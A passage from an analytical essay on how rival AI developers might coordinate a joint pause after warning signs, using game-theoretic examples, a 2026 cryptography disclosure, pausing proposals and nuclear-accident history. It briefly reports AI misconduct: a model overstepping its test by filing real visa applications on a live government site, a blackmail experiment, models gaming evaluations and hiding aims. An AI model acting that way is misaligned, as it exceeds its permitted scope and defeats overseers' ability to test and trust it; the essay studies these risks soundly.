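Knowledge of the findings had spread in stages. The companies made their discoveries separately, so each presumably knew only about its own at first, while the government knew about both. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not identify the companies or the systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, a two-sentence statement from eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations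 to upgrade but did not mention a discovery (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something" that was a big deal but that he could not give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

By then, many people knew that some companies knew something, but they had trouble working out what it was. Two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported the notice as following from that work. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark". He said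 it was valid and affected algorithms in use, and that his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. The companies and the government issued coordinated statements on 5 December, partly to avoid more such confusion. By then the warning had been common knowledge for three days, but there was no agreement on what it meant. The joint statement added who had made the discoveries and that the new standards did not share the weaknesses. The companies also played down any immediate threat, as American and British officials had already done.

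People outside the companies and governments still could not check the findings, but they had other reasons to believe them. For example, a British agency had confirmed the findings, the companies had decided to change their own systems, and two competitors had found weaknesses separately.

The last of these can make a large difference in the example of Alder and Birch. When Birch thought Alder prone to false alarms, Alder's result raised Birch's estimate of the danger only to 56%, below the two-thirds it needed to join a pause. If Birch has also had an alarming result, from a test with the same error rates as Alder's, and the two tests err independently, Birch's estimate rises to 79% (0.243/0.306). If the companies publish together, both put the danger at 79% and each knows that the other does, so both pausing is an equilibrium.

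The second result would add much less if both companies had used the same contrived scenario, because a flaw in that scenario could have produced both results. Developers that want to convince each other would therefore do better to design their tests separately and then compare results.

### Why misalignment is harder

Cryptographers can often settle whether an attack works. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was subtler and took more expert attention to check, but experts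 agreed on what they were checking. Anyone can also rerun the blackmail experiment, but getting the same percentages does not settle whether a model would behave that way in a real company, which is what the critics doubted.

The remedy for the cryptographic weaknesses also existed before anyone found them. According to Otto, the US government had already moved its deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. The discoveries gave companies a reason to speed up a switch they already planned to make. By contrast, a developer that finds its model hiding its aims has no approved replacement to switch to.

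Neither company had to admit a fault in its own product, because the weaknesses were in mathematics that others had relied on for years. Finding them was also evidence of how capable the companies' models were. A finding of misalignment would be harder to announce, because customers and regulators would ask why the company had built such a model.

But the largest difference is that a company that upgrades its encryption is better protected whether or not its competitors upgrade theirs, and it loses little if they don't. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had good reason to upgrade even if the other had found nothing. A company that pauses development alone, however, gets the worst outcome in the earlier table. The cryptography statement is therefore good evidence that rivals can turn private findings into common knowledge without an accident, but weak evidence that they would then make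 a sacrifice that is worthwhile only if their rivals make it too.

The companies restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not offer to stop building models that can find such weaknesses. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they noted that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". A developer that believes its rivals will keep building more capable AI would give much the same reason for doing so itself.

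### Agreeing in advance to pause

Rivals could also agree on how to respond to a bad test result before anyone gets one. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to do this in "Coordinated Pausing" (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development. The other developers would hear of the failure and pause related work. They would all study the capability and put safeguards in place, and each would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

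Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause together.
- Developers hire the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells them when to pause.
- A law requires developers to pause.

The voluntary version has an advantage if one company can pause before the other decides. In the earlier table, the two companies choose at the same time. Suppose instead that Alder, certain of the danger, pauses first and Birch can see that it has. Alder gets 4 if Birch follows and 0 if it doesn't. If Alder had continued, Birch would have continued too, and Alder would have got 1. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that Birch will follow is at least one in four, compared with one in two when they choose at the same time. Birch will follow if it thinks the chance of danger is above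 two-thirds, so Alder still has to convince Birch of the danger, but no longer has to convince Birch that Alder will pause. This works only if Birch can verify the pause and Alder cannot secretly resume.

A shared auditor would remove more of the doubt. The auditor would announce the result, so Birch would not have to wonder whether Alder was exaggerating, and Alder could not keep a failure to itself. Both companies would hear at the same time and would already have agreed what a failure meant. A signed agreement would have some of the same benefits, but Alaga and Schuett recognised that it might violate antitrust law.

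Agreeing on a test beforehand also creates a problem that accidents do not. If failing would mean months without progress, a company has a reason to lobby for easy tests, or to train its models to pass them without making them any safer. A model that can recognise a test may pass it even if its developer did neither. The auditor would therefore need to keep changing the tests, while the companies would want to know in advance exactly which results would require them to pause. A company that was behind might also welcome a leader's failure if the pause applied only to the most advanced work.

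Since 2023, developers have adopted parts of the idea separately. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own level, and none promised to stop if a competitor's model crossed one of these levels.

Some of the individual promises have since weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to commit alone while competitors were racing ahead. We would expect companies in an assurance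 game to behave this way when they have promised to stop individually but not together.

Developers have made more progress on telling each other about dangers. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement resembles the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme but doesn't include the pause that would follow. It could create common knowledge among the members if they all receive the same warning and can see that the others have received it. Chinese developers are not members, so the warning would not reach them.

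In September 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories could use the audits to trigger a joint pause if they accepted the same auditor, tests and standard for failure. But their commitments are voluntary, so a company whose audit went badly could still decide for itself whether to stop, and its rivals would have to guess what it would do.

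## How disagreement over an event's meaning defeats restraint

Suppose a third company, Cedar, built the model that disrupted hospital booking systems in the example at the start. Alder and Birch both saw the news, and each knows the other did. Within a week, commentators have offered five explanations, each with different implications for Alder's and Birch's own models.

| Explanation | What it suggests about other developers' models | What other developers would probably do |
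|---|---|---|
| The model had misaligned aims | Models trained in similar ways may have the same problem | Pause, if they expect their rivals to |
| Someone told the model to attack the hospitals | Their models might also obey a criminal, but would not do this unprompted | Screen users and block harmful requests |
| A hospital technician gave the model too much access | Very little, if customers set the models up properly | Tighten the default permissions |
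| Cedar skipped safety work that other companies do | Very little, for a company that considers itself careful | Continue, and try to win Cedar's customers |
| The model had a fault that Cedar has since repaired | Their models may need the same repair | Check for the fault and continue |

Only the first explanation gives Alder and Birch much reason to pause together. More than one explanation can be true, and companies obviously prefer some to others. Cedar would like people to blame the technician or accept that it has fixed the fault, while its competitors would like people to blame Cedar.

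A real incident left room for several of these readings. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A competitor could conclude that the model ignores the limits of its task, which would worry everyone, or that Anthropic should have run the test without access to the live internet.

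### How sure a developer has to be

The earlier payoff table can show how much doubt there can be before a joint pause fails. Let d be the probability that Alder assigns, after the accident, to AI being dangerous, and q the probability it assigns to Birch pausing. As before, if AI is dangerous, Alder gains 1 by pausing instead of continuing when Birch pauses, and loses 1 when Birch continues. If AI is safe, Alder loses 2 by pausing when Birch pauses, and 3 when Birch continues.

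If Birch is equally likely to pause whether or not AI is dangerous, Alder's average gain from pausing is d[q − (1 − q)] + (1 − d)[−2q − 3(1 − q)]. This simplifies to d(2q − 1) + (1 − d)(q − 3). Alder should pause if the result is at least zero, which means q ≥ (3 − 2d)/(1 + d).

The last column of the next table covers an industry with four rivals, where pausing is worthwhile only if all four pause. If each pauses independently with probability r, the chance that all four pause is r⁴, which replaces q.

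| Alder's belief that AI is dangerous (d) | Confidence it needs that one rival will pause (q) | Confidence it needs in each of four rivals (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 63% | 89% |
| 80% | 78% | 94% |
| 70% | 94% | 98% |
| 67% | 100% | 100% |

Below two-thirds, Alder should continue even if it is certain that every rival will pause.

Alder's estimate can fall below that level even if it finds none of the harmless explanations very convincing. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that misaligned aims caused the hospital failure, a 20% chance that someone misused the model, and a 10% chance of each of the other three explanations. Alder would put the danger at 95% if misaligned aims were the cause, and at 30%, its estimate before the accident, under any other explanation. Its overall estimate is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30%, or 62.5%, so it has no reason to pause even though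 it thinks misaligned aims are by far the most likely explanation.

Now suppose Alder puts the danger higher, at 90%. It has to consider how Birch interpreted the accident, because a company that blames Cedar or the technician will keep building. If every company that blames misaligned aims is 90% sure of the danger and thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival agrees, it is an equilibrium for all such companies to pause. If they put that chance at only 60%, they continue. Alder and Birch could therefore both be alarmed by the accident and still keep building, because each thought the other was slightly too likely to have blamed Cedar or the technician.

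These figures are slightly too strict if Birch is more likely to pause when AI really is dangerous. But the adjustment is small, and it doesn't help a company that has misjudged how its rival thinks.

### Why more evidence may not bring agreement

Disagreements like this may persist even as accidents accumulate. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that two people who see the same long series of evidence can disagree forever if they are even slightly unsure how the evidence is related to the truth. In standard models of learning, they end up agreeing, even if they started far apart, because the models assume that both people know this relationship.

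Their main example can be adapted to Alder and Birch. Alder initially puts the chance that AI is dangerous at two-thirds, and Birch puts it at one-third. Both then read the same long series of incident reports, each of which is either alarming or harmless. Alder expects about 80% of the reports to be alarming if AI is dangerous and about 20% if it is safe. Birch expects about 70% and 30%. Both also accept a tiny chance that the reports give no information about the danger, in which case any percentage of them could be alarming.

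Over the years, 80% of the reports are alarming. Alder expected that share if AI was dangerous, so it becomes almost certain of the danger. Birch had expected about 70% or about 30%. After enough reports, chance can't explain the gap between 80% and either figure, so Birch concludes that the reports don't indicate whether AI is dangerous and returns to its original estimate of one-third.

In the model, each side knows the other's assumptions. Before reading any reports, Alder can be confident that it will learn the truth and that Birch will not, and Birch can be just as confident of the reverse. This disagreement prevents a joint pause. Birch, which puts the probability of danger at one-third, will continue whatever Alder does. Alder can foresee this, so it continues too, although it is now almost certain of the danger.

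Birch would have been more worried if fewer of the reports had been alarming. People do sometimes reason this way, and sensibly, though it may look perverse. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that something was wrong with the measurements. If a safety test flagged every model from every company, a sceptical developer might similarly start to doubt the test.

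Whether a little uncertainty causes lasting disagreement depends on its exact form, and under some common assumptions, such as a normal distribution, it does not. When the uncertainty is small enough, the two sides' beliefs also become and stay very close for a long time before they separate, so developers might agree for long enough to act. But they would need a fair amount of evidence to reach that agreement, and after one or two serious accidents their different starting points would still matter a great deal.

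Financial markets provide evidence that professionals read the same news differently. In *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, Kandel and Pearson (1995) compared trading volumes with share returns around public announcements and found a pattern that did not fit the usual assumption that investors interpret news identically. Stock analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts did not seem to fit identical readings either. If two analysts read an announcement the same way, it should not push the higher forecast up and the lower one down.

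*Differential interpretations and trading volume*, by Bamber, Barron and Stober, later supported one of Kandel and Pearson's arguments, about heavy trading when prices barely move. Then the news has hardly changed the average opinion of what a share is worth, yet many people have found a reason to trade with each other. Investors and analysts have money or reputations at stake and see company results every quarter. Developers interpreting a new kind of AI accident would have much less practice.

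### Reading the evidence to suit oneself

The models above assume that everyone is trying to be accurate. But developers have a lot to lose if the alarming explanation is right, which could affect how they read the evidence.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, studied this in a mock lawsuit. They paired up 98 business students and gave them all the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In each pair, one student played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other the defendant. Each student predicted how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. The pairs then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes.

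On average, plaintiffs predicted about $22,000 more than defendants, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked another group to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, and in that group the gap was less than $5,000 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

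The original evidence for this bias may have exaggerated its size. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a 1995 experiment in which some people learned which side they were on before reading the case and others only afterwards. As in the original, those who knew their side first settled less often. But the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect over an effect. They still considered the replication a success because the effect went in the same direction and the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for it.

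Research on political opinions has found something similar. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested 2,355 Americans, who read a table of results from a study of a policy such as gun control. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers did better whether the result suited them or not. Well-known earlier studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues had suggested that people who are good with numbers are the most biased, because they are better at explaining away unwelcome data. If that were so, AI companies full of skilled engineers would be especially hard to convince.

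The question isn't fully settled. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports a similar test with 1,000 adults, which found Kahan's pattern when people were grouped by their existing attitude to the issue but not when they were grouped by political identity. Accuracy was also 75% higher when people saw the data on number lines than in a table. The way investigators present their findings about an accident could therefore matter quite a lot.

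According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, later studies have only partly confirmed another famous finding, that people on opposite sides become more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. People say their views have hardened, but studies that measured views before and after have not found this. If anything, the two sides moved closer together. Companies' statements after an accident might likewise make them look further apart than they are, which would itself discourage a joint pause.

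Most of these experiments gave people one study that supported their view and another that opposed it. *When the Shot Backfires* points out that this makes it easy to choose the convenient one, and that people outside the laboratory more often see a single set of findings. A clear AI failure might therefore be harder to explain away, but with five explanations circulating, a developer could still choose a convenient one.

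Together, the replications suggest that self-interest biases people's judgement, though perhaps not by much. For coordination, the bias that companies expect of each other may matter more than their actual bias. Suppose Alder has read the accident accurately and puts the danger at 90%. If it assumes that Birch, with billions of dollars at stake, has convinced itself of a reassuring explanation, then q falls below 63% and Alder continues. Birch may have read the accident just as accurately and be making the same assumption about Alder.

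### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even if everyone agrees that misaligned aims caused the hospital failure, they may not know how much more capable AI can become before a similar failure is catastrophic. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied a comparable problem in climate negotiations, where countries may know that a dangerous threshold exists but not where it is.

Barrett and Dannenberg's (2012) first experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups cooperated about equally well whether or not they knew how bad the disaster would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for triggering it.

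*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a larger experiment, with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips for €0.10 each and ten expensive ones for €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere in a certain range, and learned it after they had chosen.

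The width of the range changes what a selfish player should do. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the range is 10 chips wide, each chip within it lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. When the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, a player does better by contributing their share if the others do theirs, as in an assurance game. When it is wider, the group is in a prisoner's dilemma.

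| Chips needed | Groups that made certain of avoiding disaster | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the three conditions with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of escaping, and its chance was 7%. All the players knew the disaster was real and exactly how much it would cost them. They also broke their pledges more often as the range widened, which is a problem for developers who hope to rely on each other's promises.

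A warning shot would arrive when the race was already under way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a situation closer to this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put up to $4 a round into a shared fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and before the sixth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

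| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | $119 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | $101 | 30% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $84 and $156 | $109 | 40% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $108 and $132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the vague one made no reliable difference. With only ten groups in each condition, the increase from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them safe.

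An AI accident seems more likely to resemble the vague warning. It could show that a certain kind of model can escape its operators' control without revealing whether the next model, or one several models later, could do lasting harm. These players were all told that every point in a given range was equally likely, but nobody can tell developers that. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports an experiment in which groups did worst when they did not know the probabilities. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other studies have found no significant difference, so not knowing the probabilities may or may not make things worse.

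The payoff table shows how Alder and Birch could go wrong. Suppose an accident convinces both of them that one of the next five generations of AI will be the first dangerous one, and that each is equally likely. The chance that the next generation is dangerous is only 20%, below the two-thirds needed to stop them, so they build it. Each time a generation turns out to be safe, the chance for the next one rises, to 25%, then 33%, then 50%. They would refuse to build only the fifth, but there is an 80% chance that the first dangerous generation comes before it. Companies that looked further ahead than the next generation might stop earlier. But at every step before the last, a company that wanted to continue could truthfully say that the next model was no more likely to be dangerous than safe.

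### What an investigation could settle

Investigators can check several of the explanations for the hospital failure. They could read a record of the model's instructions to see whether someone had told it to attack, and look at the permission settings to see what the technician had allowed. They could also compare Cedar's safety work with that of other companies, and run the repaired model again to see whether the fault returned. Misaligned aims would be the hardest explanation to confirm, partly because investigators would need to recreate the situation with other developers' models to find out whether only Cedar had the problem.

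Ruling out even some of the explanations could change what Alder does. Alder had put the danger at 62.5%, too low for it to pause. If the records rule out both misuse and the technician's error, the chance that misaligned aims caused the event rises from 50% to 71%, and Alder's estimate of the danger rises to 76%. It would then pause if it were at least 83% sure that Birch would too. Birch can read the same published findings, so Alder also has more reason to expect Birch to be worried. An honest investigation could also show that Cedar had only been careless, which would give the other companies no reason to stop.

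Investigators can only use records that were kept. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. But the board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, and Microsoft said it had not kept the logs that might have shown this. In an incident involving an AI agent, such logs could be the only evidence of whether the agent had concealed its actions or simply made a mistake.

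The attack on Hugging Face did not get the kind of investigation Alder and Birch would need. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says the investigations were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

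Kara recommends requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen during training, testing or a company's internal use of a model. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did what. They would also have to show that they had fixed the failure, and other companies would learn the lessons. Governments would test "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection to encourage them to report early and candidly.

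Of these recommendations, independence and sharing would probably help rivals coordinate most. Rivals might doubt a report by Cedar's own staff, and they would not see a report that went only to a regulator.

The US government has so far concentrated on getting information to officials. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, which developers would have only if officials published what they learned.

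Other proposals would create a body mainly to investigate. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal agency to do this, arguing that only luck had limited the harm so far. In November, members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel companies to give it evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board with the same weaknesses could do little if a developer refused to hand over its logs or an administration disliked its findings.

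The usual model for such a body is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes of air crashes but does not decide who is legally at fault. US law also keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. This gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to fight over its findings. But its full investigations often take a year or more, by which time a rival could have trained another generation of AI. Aviation also has trouble with publication. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that agencies around the world have not published enough accident reports to produce recommendations that could improve safety.

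Establishing what a model did doesn't settle what other companies should do about it, but developers could agree on that beforehand. For example, they might all agree to stop training above a certain size if investigators found that a model had hidden its actions without being told to, and then found the same behaviour in models from two other companies. The mock lawsuits suggest a reason to agree early, since people settled more often when they read the case before learning which side they were on, though the effect was small. Before an accident, no developer knows whether its own model will fail or whether it will be hoping to benefit from a competitor's failure.

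Developers could also write down in advance how often they would expect certain kinds of incident if AI were dangerous, and how often if it were safe. In the earlier example, Birch dismissed the reports because they came out at 80% when it had expected 70%. If the two companies had agreed on a forecast, or at least discovered that their forecasts differed, Birch would have found it harder to dismiss them. After an accident, each developer could publish the strongest case against its own explanation, much as the students listed the weaknesses in their own side's case.

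Companies can agree on a limit without knowing where the danger begins, which is what an investigation is least likely to reveal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which groups that had to reach an intermediate target halfway through the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one. A fixed limit on the next generation of models could work similarly, because companies would know exactly what they had to do and could see whether their rivals had done it.

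The limit would still need enforcement, because a company that thought it too cautious would be tempted to cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that fear of crossing a threshold does not deter people who are very unsure where it lies, and that countries need to create penalties themselves. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

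## Past accidents compared in pairs

A few pairs of past accidents are similar enough to compare, though no two differ only in how many people heard about them. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed on the same kind of patrol in 1961, 1966 and 1968, and outsiders learned far more about the last two crashes than about the first. The Soviet Union hid the cause of a deadly 1979 leak for 13 years but could not keep a much larger leak in 1986 secret for three days. Two Boeing airliners of the same model crashed less than five months apart, and although both crashes were public, most regulators agreed on what to do only after the second. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear testing twice, and only the second limit lasted.

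### The Goldsboro crash

From the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept some nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. Up to 12 were flying at once, according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. On 24 January 1961 one of them broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had an explosive power of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

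*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes what happened to one of the bombs, drawing partly on a film that the weapons laboratory Sandia made for its staff. As the plane broke apart, it pulled out the bomb's arming pin. The bomb's parachute opened, its timer ran, its batteries switched on, and when it hit the ground it sent a signal to fire. One switch, still in the safe position, prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers knew of some 30 other incidents in which that kind of switch had operated by accident.

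Even people who knew all this could interpret it in two ways. As the film points out, one could say that the bomb had worked exactly as designed, or that only a single switch had stopped it from exploding.

The crash was public knowledge, but few people learned how close the bomb had come to exploding. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that Sandia analysed the accident within weeks. In January 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told a government meeting that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". The Defense Department's summary, reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), says only that one bomb had little damage, the other broke apart and neither exploded. A Sandia engineer's much blunter assessment did not become public until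 2013.

The secret had partly leaked long before that. The physicist Ralph Lapp claimed in the early 1960s that a single switch had prevented the explosion. *Memorandum from the Government of the USSR* (1968), sent to Washington after a later crash, cites a Western press report that four of the bomb's five switches had operated. The main rival had evidently read roughly what happened by then. But the Americans had not confirmed it and could not be sure whether Moscow believed it, so it was still well short of common knowledge.

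The internal evidence did lead to repairs. *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) reports that Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up a modification to bombs of this type on airborne alert, and that the Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure. The Center for Defense Information says the Americans also put many new safety devices on their weapons and encouraged the Soviets to do the same. They could do this without weakening their own security, because a Soviet bomb that was less likely to explode by accident made both countries safer.

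After the Goldsboro accident, officials who knew how close a bomb had come to exploding made the bombs safer but did not cut back Strategic Air Command's nuclear-armed flights. During the Cuban missile crisis, 21 months later, the command flew as many as 75 a day. An AI developer might similarly respond to a bad test result by patching the model and continuing to train.

### Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on Spain's Mediterranean coast. Seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium on the ground. Another bomb sank in the sea, and the US Navy needed more than 30 ships and 80 days to recover it.

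Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on a B-52 over Greenland because someone had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. The plane crashed on the sea ice near the American air base at Thule. One of the seven crew members died, and the explosives in all four bombs went off, spreading plutonium across the ice.

Neither Palomares nor Thule seems to have come as close to a nuclear explosion as Goldsboro, so they were probably weaker evidence of that danger. But they happened on other countries' territory and left contamination that took months to clear up. The American government tried to say little, because its policy was neither to confirm nor to deny where it kept nuclear weapons abroad. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) describes Air Force press officers at Palomares admitting that they had not yet found "the thing that is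 not a bomb". After Thule, though, the Pentagon announced within a day that the plane had carried nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the crash.

The publicity forced some governments to act on things they had been able to overlook. Denmark, which governs Greenland, had a public policy against nuclear weapons on its territory. The National Security Archive reports that a Danish prime minister had nevertheless secretly gone along with American nuclear deployments there, and its more recent posting, *The United States and Greenland* (2025), explains that the crash exposed the contradiction. The crash also came less than two days before a Danish election. The prime minister at the time declared that aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could not fly over Greenland, and after four months of talks Denmark and the United States reached a new agreement.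 Spain had already refused, after Palomares, to let nuclear-armed flights over its territory resume.

A month after the Palomares accident, the Soviet Union sent the United States a note proposing an immediate end to flights by nuclear-armed aircraft beyond national borders, and put the proposal to the disarmament conference in Geneva, as a United Nations record shows. The accident also gave the Soviet Union a propaganda victory. According to a report by the US Defense Atomic Support Agency, Eastern-bloc newspapers illustrated the accident with pictures of smelters near the village that were in ruins because of decay, not the accident. The United States replied nine days after the Soviet note and continued the flights for almost two more years.

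The day after the Thule crash, SAC ordered its crews to take the nuclear weapons off the planes, whereas the Air Force had kept flying for seven years after Goldsboro. This contrast is not clear evidence that publicity produced restraint, because the official history, Strategic Air Command (1991), says that the two accidents "alone were insufficient" to end the patrols. It adds that the patrols' cost had become unacceptable and that the United States now had missiles that could survive a Soviet attack and respond quickly. The Defense Department gave the same three reasons in its list of accidents.

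SAC had flown the patrols and may have wanted to play down the accidents. But according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, the number of bombers on patrol had already fallen to four by the time of Palomares. *Unredacted* reports that senior defense officials had been trying for several years to end the flights, and that Thule finally let them do so. The crash probably decided when the patrols ended, and perhaps saved a few more years of argument. Without the missiles and the officials who already wanted to stop, though, it might have changed as little as Palomares did.

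The Soviet Union gave up nothing in return. It may have had nothing comparable to give up, since it is not known to have kept armed bombers in the air in the same way. Its leaders may not have realised that the Americans had stopped. On 15 April 1968, twelve weeks after SAC's order, the Politburo was still demanding an immediate halt to the flights in its *Directive Sent to the Soviet Ambassador, Washington* (1968). Or they may have known and found the complaint too useful to drop. In February, the Politburo had told its delegate to persuade unaligned countries to support a ban, in its *Directive Sent to Cde. Roshchin, Soviet Representative, Geneva* (1968).

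The United States could stop without any assurance from Moscow because it no longer lost much by stopping alone. If it had still depended on the bombers to survive a surprise attack, it would have been much closer to Alder's position, and a crash in Greenland would not have reassured it about Soviet intentions.

Palomares and Thule also led to a broader review of nuclear safety than Goldsboro had. The National Security Archive reports that the government then set a new standard that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in the arsenal should be no more than one in a million per year. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not show whether some weapons met such a standard. Senior officials counted the near misses as successes because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, and so decided that further study and gradual improvement would be enough.

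### The 1971 accident agreement

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war, and to give notice of missile tests that crossed its borders towards the other country.

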